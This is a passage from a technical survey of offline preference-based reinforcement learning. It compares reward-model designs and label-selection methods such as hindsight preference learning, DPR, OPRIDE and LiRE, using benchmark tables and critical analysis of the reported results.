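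Kim and colleagues themselves labelled 100 or 1,000 pairs per AntMaze dataset and 100 or 500 per locomotion or robot-arm dataset. They trained policies with IQL and compared their model with the per-step baseline and an LSTM. The LSTM, an older type of sequence network, used history but weighted all steps equally. The table gives averages over four datasets per group and eight runs per dataset, and the robot-arm scores are success rates.

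| Tasks | True reward | Per-step | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Most of the locomotion gain comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, where the transformer scored 84.5 and the per-step network 11.6. A later replication suggests that much of this gap had little to do with the transformer's use of history. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) reran both models on the same human labels but replaced negative rewards with zero. The per-step network then scored 64.3 and the transformer 77.4. Without negative rewards, the hopper can't gain by falling and ending the episode early.

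The double backflip is better evidence that history matters. Kim and colleagues used 300 human labels to teach the simulated hopper to rotate twice in each jump. An agent trained on a per-step reward failed to learn this, plausibly because the hopper's current state does not show how many rotations it has completed.

The transformer helped on some tasks and hurt on others when tested on the Meta-World recordings that Choi and colleagues built to require a good reward. With 500 scripted labels, its average success rate over eight tasks was 40.9%, compared with 40.4% for the per-step network. With 1,000 labels, the transformer averaged 38.7% and the per-step network 43.8%. *Search-Based Credit Assignment* repeats the comparison on the same recordings, also using IQL but with fewer labels. The table shows success rates (%) for the six tasks that both papers cover.

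| Task | Per-step, 500 labels (Choi and colleagues) | Transformer, 500 labels (Choi and colleagues) | Per-step, 200 labels (*Search-Based Credit Assignment*) | Transformer, 200 labels (*Search-Based Credit Assignment*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 50.2 | 68.7 | 44.0 | 43.2 |
| Pull a lever | 50.5 | 82.4 | 95.2 | 72.8 |
| Close a box | 10.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Sweep off a table | 79.8 | 43.1 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
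| Sweep into a hole | 24.8 | 20.5 | 24.8 | 54.4 |
| Open a drawer | 98.1 | 88.7 | 94.8 | 83.2 |

The transformer did worse at sweeping off a table and opening a drawer in both papers, but the results for pulling a lever and sweeping into a hole reversed from one paper to the other. With the per-step network, the success rate for pulling the lever was much higher with 200 labels in one paper than with 500 in the other. More labels should not make a reward model that much worse, so differences in training set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. A reader therefore can't attribute a gap of 20 or 30 points on one task to the form of the reward model without a replication.

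### Looking ahead within the segment

Gao and colleagues instead made the reward depend on what happens next. In their example of the problem, a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. The four labelled comparisons include the good state three times and the bad state twice, and the good state always wins. A per-step model may then credit part of the win to the risky action itself. In 500 training runs, such a model predicted every label correctly but scored the risky action above the safe one in almost half of the runs.

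Hindsight preference learning scores a segment as

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t\mid \sigma_{t:t+k}),$$

so the reward for a step depends on the next $k$ steps, stopping at the end of the segment. The standard setting is $k=5$. Because several future states and actions make an unwieldy input, a variational autoencoder first compresses them into a short code $z$. This is a pair of networks, one that compresses data and one that reconstructs it. A third network learns which codes are likely after each state and action, using the whole unlabelled dataset.

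To score a step, the method draws 20 likely futures and averages the rewards they would give:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{l=1}^{20} r(s,a,z^{(l)}).$$

If the risky action gets 1 when it leads to the good state and $-1$ when it leads to the bad one, its average reward is about $0.1-0.9=-0.8$. The safe action is worth 0, so the ranking is now correct. In the experiment, the method reliably scored the safe action higher.

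The per-step error in the gamble need not lead to a bad policy. Suppose a model gives segments with good, neutral and bad outcomes total rewards of 2, 0 and $-2$. The risky action then has an expected return of $0.1\times2-0.9\times2=-1.6$, however the model divides these totals between the two steps. So reinforcement learning can still choose the safe action, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Errors in assigning credit to steps matter more when segments cover only part of an episode, or when the policy recombines steps in ways that no labelled segment shows.

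Averaging over recorded futures assumes that the agent will continue as the recorded policies did, so a good action will get a low reward if those policies usually failed to take advantage of it. The reward for a step also already reflects its likely consequences, so adding up rewards over an episode can count those consequences more than once.

The tests used IQL and compared hindsight preference learning with a per-step network, Preference Transformer, imitation of the preferred segments, and a method without a reward model. On the four locomotion datasets, with Kim and colleagues' 500 or 100 human labels, hindsight preference learning averaged 90.0, Preference Transformer 80.6, and the per-step network 77.7. On Meta-World, with 500 scripted labels, hindsight preference learning opened a drawer 95% of the time, but the other two reward models already succeeded around 90% of the time.

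The most striking result was for a simulated hand learning from human demonstrations to turn a pen. Hindsight preference learning scored 70.9, compared with 14.1 for the per-step network and 78.5 for the true reward. But in *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same recordings and IQL, with different human labels, and their per-step network scored 57.2. On a second pen dataset, their per-step network scored 57.7, while Gao and colleagues report 33.1 for hindsight preference learning. The large gap on the first dataset may therefore come more from a weak baseline than from the benefit of looking ahead.

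### Classifying steps with a diffusion model

Pang and colleagues avoid dividing up a segment's total by giving each step its own training target. Their reward comes from a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover data from random noise. They add noise $\epsilon$ to a state-action pair, have the network predict the noise, and convert its squared error into a number between 0 and 1:

$$D(s,a)=\exp\!\left(-\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(s,a)\rVert^2\right).$$

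Training raises $\log D$ for every step of a preferred segment and $\log(1-D)$ for every step of a rejected one. The reward is $-\log(1-D)$, averaged over noise levels.

In effect, this is a classifier that estimates whether a step came from a preferred segment. If a kind of step occurs four times as often in preferred segments as in rejected ones, an ideal classifier gives $D=0.8$ and a reward of about 1.61. A step equally common in both gets $D=0.5$ and a reward of about 0.69. In the robot-arm example, reaching and grasping both come from the preferred segment, so they would get equal rewards, and the method would still need other comparisons to learn that grasping matters.

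It also discards information about which segments were compared. A mediocre segment counts as good if it beat a terrible one. A second version, C-DPR, is meant to address this by running the network twice, once told that the step is from a preferred segment and once that it is not:

$$D^c=\frac{D(s,a\mid +)}{D(s,a\mid +)+D(s,a\mid -)}.$$

But its loss still treats each step separately and has no term that compares the two segments in a pair.

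The main tests used human labels from crowd workers, with 2,000 pairs in the full set, on nine locomotion datasets and six for a simulated hand. Besides Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and IQL, Pang and colleagues trained policies with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that adds an imitation term to the policy's objective. These are their locomotion averages:

| Offline algorithm | Per-step | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR |
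|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 52.4 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| IQL | 72.7 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| TD3+BC | 45.9 | 51.8 | 79.5 | 81.1 |

On the hand tasks, C-DPR raised IQL's average from 20.1 to 29.0, but it did not improve on the per-step network with CQL or TD3+BC. The baselines again varied between implementations. On locomotion, the transformer with TD3+BC scored 71.8 in the label collection's original paper, 20 points more than in the rerun.

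The diffusion rewards are also positive by construction, which encourages the hopper and walker to stay upright. A per-step network with only positive outputs would be a useful control. Pang and colleagues write that they don't know why their approach beats the Bradley-Terry model.

Their test with fewer labels shows that some of these datasets depend little on the reward. With IQL and only two labelled pairs, DPR averaged 64.8 on locomotion, compared with 76.9 for 50 pairs and 78.8 for 2,000. On hopper-medium, it scored 72.5 with two pairs and 74.5 with 2,000. The number of labels mattered more on hopper-medium-replay, where DPR scored 33.9 with two pairs, 78.3 with 50 and 87.5 with 2,000, so the labels did improve the reward there.

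### Weighting steps by a demonstration

The methods so far infer the important steps from labels and recordings. *Search-Based Credit Assignment* adds a single expert demonstration. For each step of a labelled segment, the method finds the most similar state-action pair in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. The weight of the step is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}e^{-d_j/\tau}},$$

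and the Bradley-Terry formula uses $\sum_t w_t\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ in place of the plain sum. With $\tau=0.7$, the best setting in the paper's tests, three steps at distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A label therefore changes the score of the first step about seven times as much as that of the third. The reward model itself remains a per-step network.

The weights measure similarity to the demonstration, not importance. A routine reach that the expert also made can get as much weight as the decisive grasp. Because the weights in each segment add up to 1, a segment that never resembles the demonstration has as much total weight as one that follows it closely.

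The tests used Choi and colleagues' recordings of eight Meta-World tasks, with scripted labels and IQL. With 100 labels, average success rose from 45% for the per-step network to 62%. With 200, it rose from 42% to 69%. Box closing improved most, from 2% to 47% with 100 labels. The best method without a demonstration, Choi and colleagues' ranked lists, averaged 54% with 100 labels and 56% with 200.

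The fairest comparison is with methods that also had the demonstration. One of them created extra comparisons in which the expert demonstration is preferred to ordinary recordings, and it averaged 47% and 45%. This suggests that the weighting itself helps, not just the extra data. But on one sweeping task, a reward based only on similarity to the demonstration led to success 54% of the time, compared with 50% for the weighted method with 100 labels. With 200 labels from experienced human annotators, the weighted method closed the box 56% of the time, compared with 19% for the transformer.

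The paper also compares the learned rewards directly with the true ones. On a peg-unplugging task, over 40% of steps have a true reward below 0.05 on a normalised scale, while the per-step network gives most steps about 0.4 to 0.5. The divergence between the true and learned reward distributions was 4.46 for that network and 0.48 for the weighted method. This measure compares only how often each reward value occurs, so a model could do well on it while giving high rewards to the wrong steps. The plots of individual segments are more relevant and show the weighted rewards following the true ones more closely, but they cover only a few examples.

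### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

All these models assume that some sum or average of rewards explains a preference, or that preferred segments contain better steps. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people judge regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. With $\ell$ for the logistic function, the usual summed-reward model is $P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\ell(\sum_{\sigma_1} r-\sum_{\sigma_2} r)$. The regret model is

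$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\ell\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big),\qquad \text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the optimal policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following that policy. An optimal action has zero regret.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps directly away from it. Both segments have a total reward of $-2$, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. But in the second segment the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so the regret is 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first segment.

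When outcomes are certain, the regret of a segment of $H$ steps is also

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{\sigma} r+V^*(s_H)\Big).$$

This form shows that the summed-reward model leaves out the value of the situation at the start and end of the clip. For example, a car heading for a wall may have lost no reward yet, but viewers can see the crash coming.

Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 preferences collected from 50 people about a delivery van in a grid world. The participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts before labelling. On held-out labels, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the observed answers a probability of 57%, and the summed-reward model 54%, so regret fits better but neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward,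 people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more.

The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the other model when trained on about 18 to 90 human labels. With about 180 or more, both models always produced them. These results come from one small grid world, where the researchers could calculate the best behaviour. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which may be hard in a task they don't know well.

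Kim and colleagues found a related discrepancy in robot control, where human and scripted teachers often disagreed. In one AntMaze example, the person considered which way the robot was heading, which the script did not account for. Results with scripted teachers therefore can't show whether a reward model captures this kind of judgement.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but researchers fit the summed-reward model, the network approximates the optimal advantage rather than the reward. The optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, is the negative of a step's regret. In the goal example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of $-2$.

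Using the exact advantage as a reward does not change the best policy for any discount factor, because the best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less. It can also make learning easier, because the agent can find the best action from the immediate reward alone. This may explain why the summed-reward model often works with human labels even though it describes human judgement poorly.

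Errors in the learned scores can undo this. If the network overestimates both scores by 1.5, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step back earns $-0.5$. Without discounting, an agent that maximizes total reward would then pace back and forth forever, because each pair of steps earns 1 point. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step would still head for the goal.

In 1,080 grid-world runs with simulated regret-based labels, the two ways of using the scores led to different performance in 75. The researchers correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of these, based on whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round a loop and whether the best policy finishes the task. They reduced the problem by including segments that continue after the episode ends, with the agent staying in its final state. This brought the best score in each state closer to 0, but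 did not make it exactly 0.

The opposite mistake, treating the learned scores as advantages when people judge by summed reward, can also be serious. The agent will choose the highest immediate reward and ignore what follows. In the goal example, every step loses 1 point, so a step towards the goal scores no better than any other.

Fitting a reward function with the regret model takes a lot of computation, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward and change each time training updates it. Knox and colleagues approximated them in the grid world by combining policies they had prepared in advance, assuming the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Contrastive preference learning avoids the problem by learning a policy directly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that the summed-reward model remains appealing because it is simpler to use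 and much research already builds on it.

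## Which comparisons should people be asked to make?

An archive of recordings contains far more pairs of segments than anyone can label. A thousand segments make 499,500 pairs, while studies usually collect between ten and a thousand answers. Many random pairs are of little use, because the reward model may already predict the answer correctly or both segments may show behaviour that no good policy would repeat. Active selection tries to avoid such pairs by using the answers so far to choose the next one. Ranked-list methods instead order the questions so that each answer settles several comparisons at once.

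### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Shin and colleagues tested active selection on fixed datasets with a method called OPRL. It trains seven reward networks on the same labels from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on pairs where the labels leave little doubt and disagree on others. For each candidate pair, let $p$ be the share of networks that predict a person would prefer the first segment. The disagreement score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when all seven agree and about 0.24 when they split four to three. A person labels the pair with the highest score, the networks train on the new label, and the process repeats.

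Disagreement counts votes and ignores how confident each network is. OPRL's alternative, information gain, takes confidence into account. If network $i$ of $M$ gives the first segment a probability $P_i$ of winning, then

$$\text{gain}=H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i P_i\Big)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(P_i),\qquad H(P)=-P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

$H$ measures uncertainty about the answer in bits. Suppose half the networks give 0.9 and half give 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each network alone has 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If half give 0.51 and half give 0.49, the average is still 0.5, but each network alone has almost 1 bit of uncertainty. The gain is then only 0.0003 bits, although the disagreement score is 0.25 in both cases.

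The table shows OPRL's scores with each rule on the five tasks where Shin and colleagues found that useless rewards clearly hurt performance. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the true reward. Each score averages three runs.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
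| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Random pairs beat disagreement by 21 points on traffic merging, although the paper's discussion reports that disagreement won on all five tasks. Disagreement's lead in the medium maze shrank from 15 points to less than one when Shin and colleagues gave less weight to the best and worst of the three runs. When they replaced their usual offline algorithm with Conservative Q-Learning, disagreement did worse than random pairs in both mazes. They also tried replacing the seven networks with a single network run 30 times with random units switched off, which needs less computation. With that substitute, disagreement did worse than random pairs on four of the five tasks, and information gain did worse on all five.

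Active selection made the reward models more accurate. In the medium maze, after ten rounds of questions, the model trained on random pairs ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 78% for disagreement and 82% for information gain. But the policy trained with information gain was no better than the one trained with random pairs. On traffic merging, disagreement also gave the more accurate reward model but the worse policy.

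The benefit of choosing pairs by disagreement also depends on the number of labels. On halfcheetah-random, it was largest when the process began with 50 random pairs, and smaller with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels are too few for the networks' disagreement to be informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without any selection. Choi and colleagues made a set of Meta-World recordings that require a good reward. On these, OPRL with 500 labels averaged 42.5% success over eight tasks, barely above the 40.4% of the plain pairwise baseline with random pairs. With 1,000 labels, OPRL averaged 43.0% and the baseline 43.8%.

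Retraining between questions keeps human labellers waiting. In Shin and colleagues' study with six participants, the networks could not update fast enough, so each participant labelled 100 random pairs in advance and the algorithm chose 15 of those. Policies trained on individual participants' labels averaged 119.8 with random selection and 117.3 with selection by disagreement. After pooling all 600 labels, the scores were 122.5 and 122.6, respectively. Shin and colleagues think such selection needs a larger pool to help, but the study gives no evidence that it helps with human labels.

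One reason may be that choosing pairs by disagreement can favour close calls, like the pair above to which every network gave roughly even odds. People may struggle to tell the two segments in such a pair apart and answer inconsistently. CLARIFY, a 2025 method by Mu and colleagues, tries to avoid these pairs. It learns a representation in which clearly different segments are well separated, using contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items near each other and dissimilar ones far apart. Tests with an error-free scripted teacher would understate the benefit of avoiding close calls, because the script orders two nearly equal segments as reliably as two very different ones.

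### Asking about behaviour that might be optimal

People may be able to answer a question easily even though the answer doesn't help find the best policy. *OPRIDE* gives an example in which an agent has four actions. Two end the episode with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. The other two give a reward of exactly 0 but lead to states from which the agent can get high rewards. Choosing comparisons by reward uncertainty would mean asking a person to compare the first two actions, although the best policy takes neither.

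Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid such questions by asking only about policies that might turn out to be best. Their method, Sim-OPRL, does not take its segments from the recordings. It first trains several models of the environment on the recorded transitions, each of which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then repeats four steps:

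1. Fit several reward models to the labels so far.
2. For each reward model, train a policy inside the learned environment, with a penalty wherever the environment models disagree. Each policy is a candidate for the best one.
3. Run the candidates in the learned environment and find the two simulated trajectories whose predicted preference varies most between the reward models.
4. Ask a person to compare them.

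The method therefore favors uncertainty about the reward, which a person can resolve, and penalizes uncertainty about the environment, which only more recordings could resolve. In an ablation on a toy problem, the method performed worse without the penalty for uncertain transitions.

Pace and colleagues prove bounds on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. When the questions come from recorded trajectories, the part of the bound due to reward errors grows with a factor for how poorly the recordings cover the best policy. Simulated questions remove that factor. Coverage still limits the environment model, however. If $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall and $\epsilon_T$ the part caused by errors in the environment model, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

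$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2}.$$

If the acceptable shortfall is 20 points, raising the environment error from 10 to 15 points would quadruple the number of labels needed. With an environment error of 20 points, no number of labels would be enough to guarantee the target.

Pace and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The last column is for a method that can run its candidates in the real environment.

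| Task | Recorded pairs, chosen by uncertainty | Simulated pairs | Pairs from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room grid | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| halfcheetah-random | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

On halfcheetah-random, choosing recorded pairs at random required 108 comparisons. Choosing them by uncertainty saved about a third of these, and simulation saved about a fifth more. The largest practical saving was on the sepsis task, but the imperfect environment model still added comparisons there, since using the real environment cut the number by a further two thirds.

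With simulated pairs, people can't simply watch replays of real recordings. They must be able to judge sequences of states predicted by a model, which may describe something impossible where the model is wrong. Pace and colleagues see an advantage for hospital data, because experts could assess synthetic patients without seeing real patients' records.

### Ten answers per task

*OPRIDE* also looks for questions that bear on the best policy, but takes them from the recordings. It trains two reward models on resampled versions of the labels. They share most of their layers to save time. Each reward model then gets its own value function, which IQL trains on the recordings. The next question is the pair of segments that maximises

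$$\Big|\big(V_1(\sigma_1)-V_2(\sigma_1)\big)-\big(V_1(\sigma_2)-V_2(\sigma_2)\big)\Big|,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two value functions. Suppose $V_1$ puts the first segment at 10 and the second at 4, while $V_2$ puts them at 5 and 9. One favours the first segment by 6 and the other favours the second by 4, so the score is 10 and the answer will count heavily against one of them. If $V_1$ gives 10 and 8 and $V_2$ gives 5 and 3, both favour the first segment by 2 and the score is 0, even though they differ by 5 on each segment.

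Values are better suited to this than rewards because a state's value is the return the agent can expect if it acts well from that state onward. In the four-action example, a good policy takes one of the two actions that lead to high returns, so the unknown rewards of the other two don't affect the value of the state where the agent chooses.

The second part of the method guards against overrated rewards. After the last answer, IQL trains the final policy on the average of the two reward models. In each training batch, the 30% of steps with the most disagreement about their Q-values get a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.99. A next state with an estimated value of 10 then adds 7 to the value of the current action instead of 9.9. This makes uncertain actions less attractive only when values are positive, as they are under the paper's assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the next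 state had a value of −10, it would add −7 instead of −9.9, so the rule would favour the uncertain action.

The Meta-World tests used 1,000 recordings per task, 50 from a noisy scripted expert and 950 from a version of it that acted at random 80% of the time. With only ten labels on segments of 50 steps, the method averaged a normalised return of 67.3 across the ten main tasks (the paper prints this average as 65.3). Information-directed reward learning, an earlier method that also chooses questions based on their relevance to finding the best policy, averaged 57.0. Preference Transformer averaged 31.4 and OPRL 30.4. The differences were smaller in AntMaze, where the new method scored 56.8, information-directed reward learning 52.8 and Preference Transformer 50.4.

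An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks separates the two parts of the method. These are the averages of its scores:

| Choice of pairs | Discount schedule | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Preference Transformer) | no | 45.8 |
| Random | yes | 58.1 |
| Disagreement about rewards | yes | 56.8 |
| Disagreement about values | yes | 83.5 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement about rewards did no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by disagreement about values added about 25 points, two thirds of which came from peg insertion and sweeping. The discount schedule added about 12 points. Another ablation is meant to show that lowering the discount factor works better than penalising the rewards, but its scores for penalised rewards are identical to those from a run with random pairs. The comparison therefore changes how the pairs are chosen as well as the penalty.

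A separate test on seven tasks includes useless rewards as a control. On sweeping, the method scored 78.5, compared with 29.0 for a reward of zero. On pushing an object, the method scored 59.1 and a reward of zero scored 57.5, so ten labels added almost nothing. The 57.5 is puzzling because IQL with zero rewards should behave much like imitation, and the paper elsewhere reports 1.2 for plain imitation on the same task.

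More labels helped up to about 30. On the hammer task, returns rose from 50.3 with ten labels to 79.1 with 30 and 79.9 with 100. In a test with human labels, 15 people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs per task in five Atari games. The method scored highest in every game. In Pong, it scored 17.8, compared with 15.3 for information-directed reward learning.

The paper also proves that the loss from limited feedback shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The proof is for an idealised version of the method, which explicitly limits its questions to policies that might be optimal. The tested version uses the value rule instead of this limit and has to retrain its value functions before each question. Before the tenth question, it retrains them for 100,000 steps.

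### Building a ranked list

If a person prefers segment A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C, so there is no need to ask. LiRE, a method Choi and colleagues introduced with their datasets, uses this property, called transitivity, to get many training pairs from each answer. It keeps a list of segments ranked by preference, with equally good ones in the same group.

Suppose the list has seven groups, numbered from worst to best. A person first compares a new segment with one from the middle group, group 4. If the new segment is better, the person next compares it with one from group 6. If it is worse than the segment from group 6, the last comparison is with one from group 5. If it is better than that one, it forms a new group between 5 and 6. These three answers determine how it compares with every segment on the list. If the person judges two segments equal at any point, the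 new segment joins that group and the search ends. This procedure is called binary insertion sort.

With a budget of 500 answers, Choi and colleagues built five separate lists of segments, using 100 answers for each. On average, each answer placed 0.474 segments, so 500 answers placed about 237, or 47 per list. Sorting 47 segments with no ties would take around 200 answers. Each list took only half that because many segments tied, leaving about nine groups per list. A list of 47 segments contains $47\times46/2=1{,}081$ pairs, so five lists would contain about 5,400. The reported average of 11.33 pairs per answer, which includes longer lists, gives about 5,700.

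*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2023) introduced SeqRank, which requires less sorting. People compare each new segment with one already collected. If they prefer B to A and C to B, SeqRank infers that they also prefer C to A. But if they prefer B to both A and C, it can't infer a preference between A and C, so the chains stay short, with 2.3 groups on average.

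| With 500 answers | Different segments | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | up to 1,000 | 500 |
| SeqRank | about 500 | about 1,100 |
| LiRE | about 237 | about 5,700 |

The 5,700 pairs all follow from the original 500 judgements, so any reward function that puts the compared segments in the right order will also get the derived pairs right. The derived pairs do change how hard training pushes each score. At the start, when all segments have equal totals, each pair pushes its winner up by 0.5 and its loser down by 0.5. In a list of nine segments, the best wins eight pairs and gets a total push of +4, the second-best gets +3, the middle one 0 and the worst −4. With independent pairs, a winner gets +0.5 whether it was excellent or just less bad than its opponent.

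### A score function that stretches high rewards

LiRE also changes the Bradley-Terry formula. It drops the exponentials and uses

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2},$$

where the reward of each step lies between 0 and 2 so that the totals stay positive. The prediction now depends on the ratio of the totals, not their difference. Suppose B beats A with a probability of 0.8 and C beats B with the same probability. Under the usual formula, each win adds 1.39 to the total, for example 2, 3.39 and 4.77. Under the linear formula, each win multiplies it by four, giving 2, 8 and 32. Good segments therefore end up much further apart than poor ones, which may help a policy to tell success from near-success.

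Adding a constant to every step's reward changes the ratio, so labels on equal-length segments constrain the constant here, unlike under the usual formula. They no longer determine the scale, since doubling every reward leaves the ratio unchanged. This makes little difference in LiRE's experiments, because Choi and colleagues rescale all learned rewards to between 0 and 1 before training the policy.

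The table shows success rates (%) with 500 scripted labels for pairs and lists, each with the usual and the linear formula. Independent pairs with the usual formula are the plain pairwise baseline, and the last row averages all eight tasks.

| Task | Pairs, usual | Lists, usual | Pairs, linear | Lists, linear (LiRE) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 9.6 | 12.9 | 36.9 | 67.2 | 88.3 |
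| Press a button behind a wall | 0.1 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 79.1 | 56.3 |
| Close a box | 10.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 51.5 | 93.4 |
| Pull a lever | 50.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
| Sweep into a hole | 24.8 | 24.9 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 78.8 |
| Sweep off a table | 79.8 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 98.3 |
| Average of eight tasks | 40.4 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 74.8 | 86.1 |

The linear formula alone raises the average by 13 points and lists alone raise it by about 5, but using both raises it by 34. On the task of sweeping an object into a hole, the whole gain comes from the formula.

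Part of this is an effect of short training. The reward models behind these scores trained for 300 epochs, or passes over the pairs. When Choi and colleagues trained for 5,000 epochs, the plain baseline rose from 40.4% to 56.7%, lists with the usual formula from 45.9% to 74.6%, and LiRE from 74.8% to 81.0%. The linear formula's apparent advantage on lists therefore shrank from about 29 points to about 6. With the usual formula, lists still led independent pairs by 18 points, but they probably also received far more updates over the same number of epochs. At 512 pairs per update, one pass over 500 pairs takes a single update, while one pass over 5,700 takes about twelve.

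### How far the lists help

LiRE also needed fewer labels. It averaged 66.1% with 200 labels and 82.9% with 1,000, while the plain baseline averaged 43.8% with 1,000. SeqRank with the linear formula reached 61.8% with 500 labels and 67.5% with 1,000.

All three preference methods used the linear formula and 500 labels on the three DeepMind Control Suite tasks. The scores are episode returns, and the zero-reward column is a low baseline.

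| Task | Zero reward | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, hopping | 18.9 | 54.0 | 80.8 | 99.1 | 158.0 |
| Walker, walking | 189.6 | 677.4 | 698.8 | 822.3 | 839.6 |
| Humanoid, walking | 60.4 | 84.4 | 80.7 | 104.1 | 250.9 |

For the walker, the policy trained on the learned reward is almost as good as the one trained on the true reward. For the humanoid, LiRE has the best learned reward, but it closes less than a quarter of the performance gap between training with zero reward and training with the true reward.

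Choi and colleagues also plotted learned rewards against true rewards for segments of the box-closing task. The correlation is visibly stronger with lists than with independent pairs, and the linear formula widens the gaps among the best segments. These plots add direct evidence about the rewards to the policy results. But they only show segments used in training, so they show how well the model fits its labels and leave out how it scores the rest of the recordings.

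Placing each segment precisely leaves fewer answers for new segments, and a reward model trained on 237 segments may learn less about the archive than one trained on 1,000. Choi and colleagues tested this trade-off by varying the number of answers per list. With 500 answers in total, success on the lever task was 70% with independent pairs, 93% with 20 answers per list and 99% with a single list. Across the same range, success at pressing a button from above rose from 37% to 78%. Precision mattered more than variety on these tasks, which all have narrow datasets from one agent's training runs. Using more segments might work better for an archive with more varied behaviour.

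Lists and active selection don't always combine well. When Choi and colleagues chose new segments by OPRL's disagreement rule, LiRE improved on pulling a lever and sweeping into a hole but got worse at pressing the button. They suspect that the rule picked too many similar segments. *OPRIDE* reports that its own method averaged 67.3 on its ten Meta-World tasks and LiRE 60.5. LiRE probably had the same ten answers as the other methods there, which would let it place only about six segments and obtain some 15 pairs. That would make the result weak evidence about larger budgets.

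### When judgements do not form a ranking

One wrong answer can produce many wrong labels in a sorted list, but only one when pairs are independent. If a segment belongs at the top of a seven-group list but the person wrongly ranks it below group 4, it can't be placed any higher, and its labels against every segment in groups 4 to 7 are wrong. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by flipping up to 30% of the scripted answers. LiRE's success fell less steeply than that of independent pairs with the same linear formula. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% of answers flipped still did better than independent pairs with none flipped, apparently because the many correct pairs outweighed the errors.

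Random errors are easier to handle than circular preferences, because they tend to cancel out. A person might consistently prefer A to B for its speed, B to C for its posture and C to A for its smoothness. No single reward function can fit all three preferences. If people compare independent pairs, the conflict shows up as a loss that training cannot remove. In a ranked list, once A is above B and B is above C, the person is never asked to compare A and C, and the list shows the opposite of what they would have said. Choi and colleagues suggest a separate list for each quality that people care about, but have not tested it.

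Ties cause a similar problem even with their scripted teacher, because of its 12.5-point threshold for equality. If three segments have totals of 100, 110 and 120, the teacher rates the first equal to the second and the second equal to the third, but prefers the third to the first. If the middle one enters the list first, the other two both join its group, and LiRE trains on a label that marks them as equal. Lowering the threshold improved LiRE's policies. With a threshold of 25 on the button task, LiRE did about as well as independent pairs.

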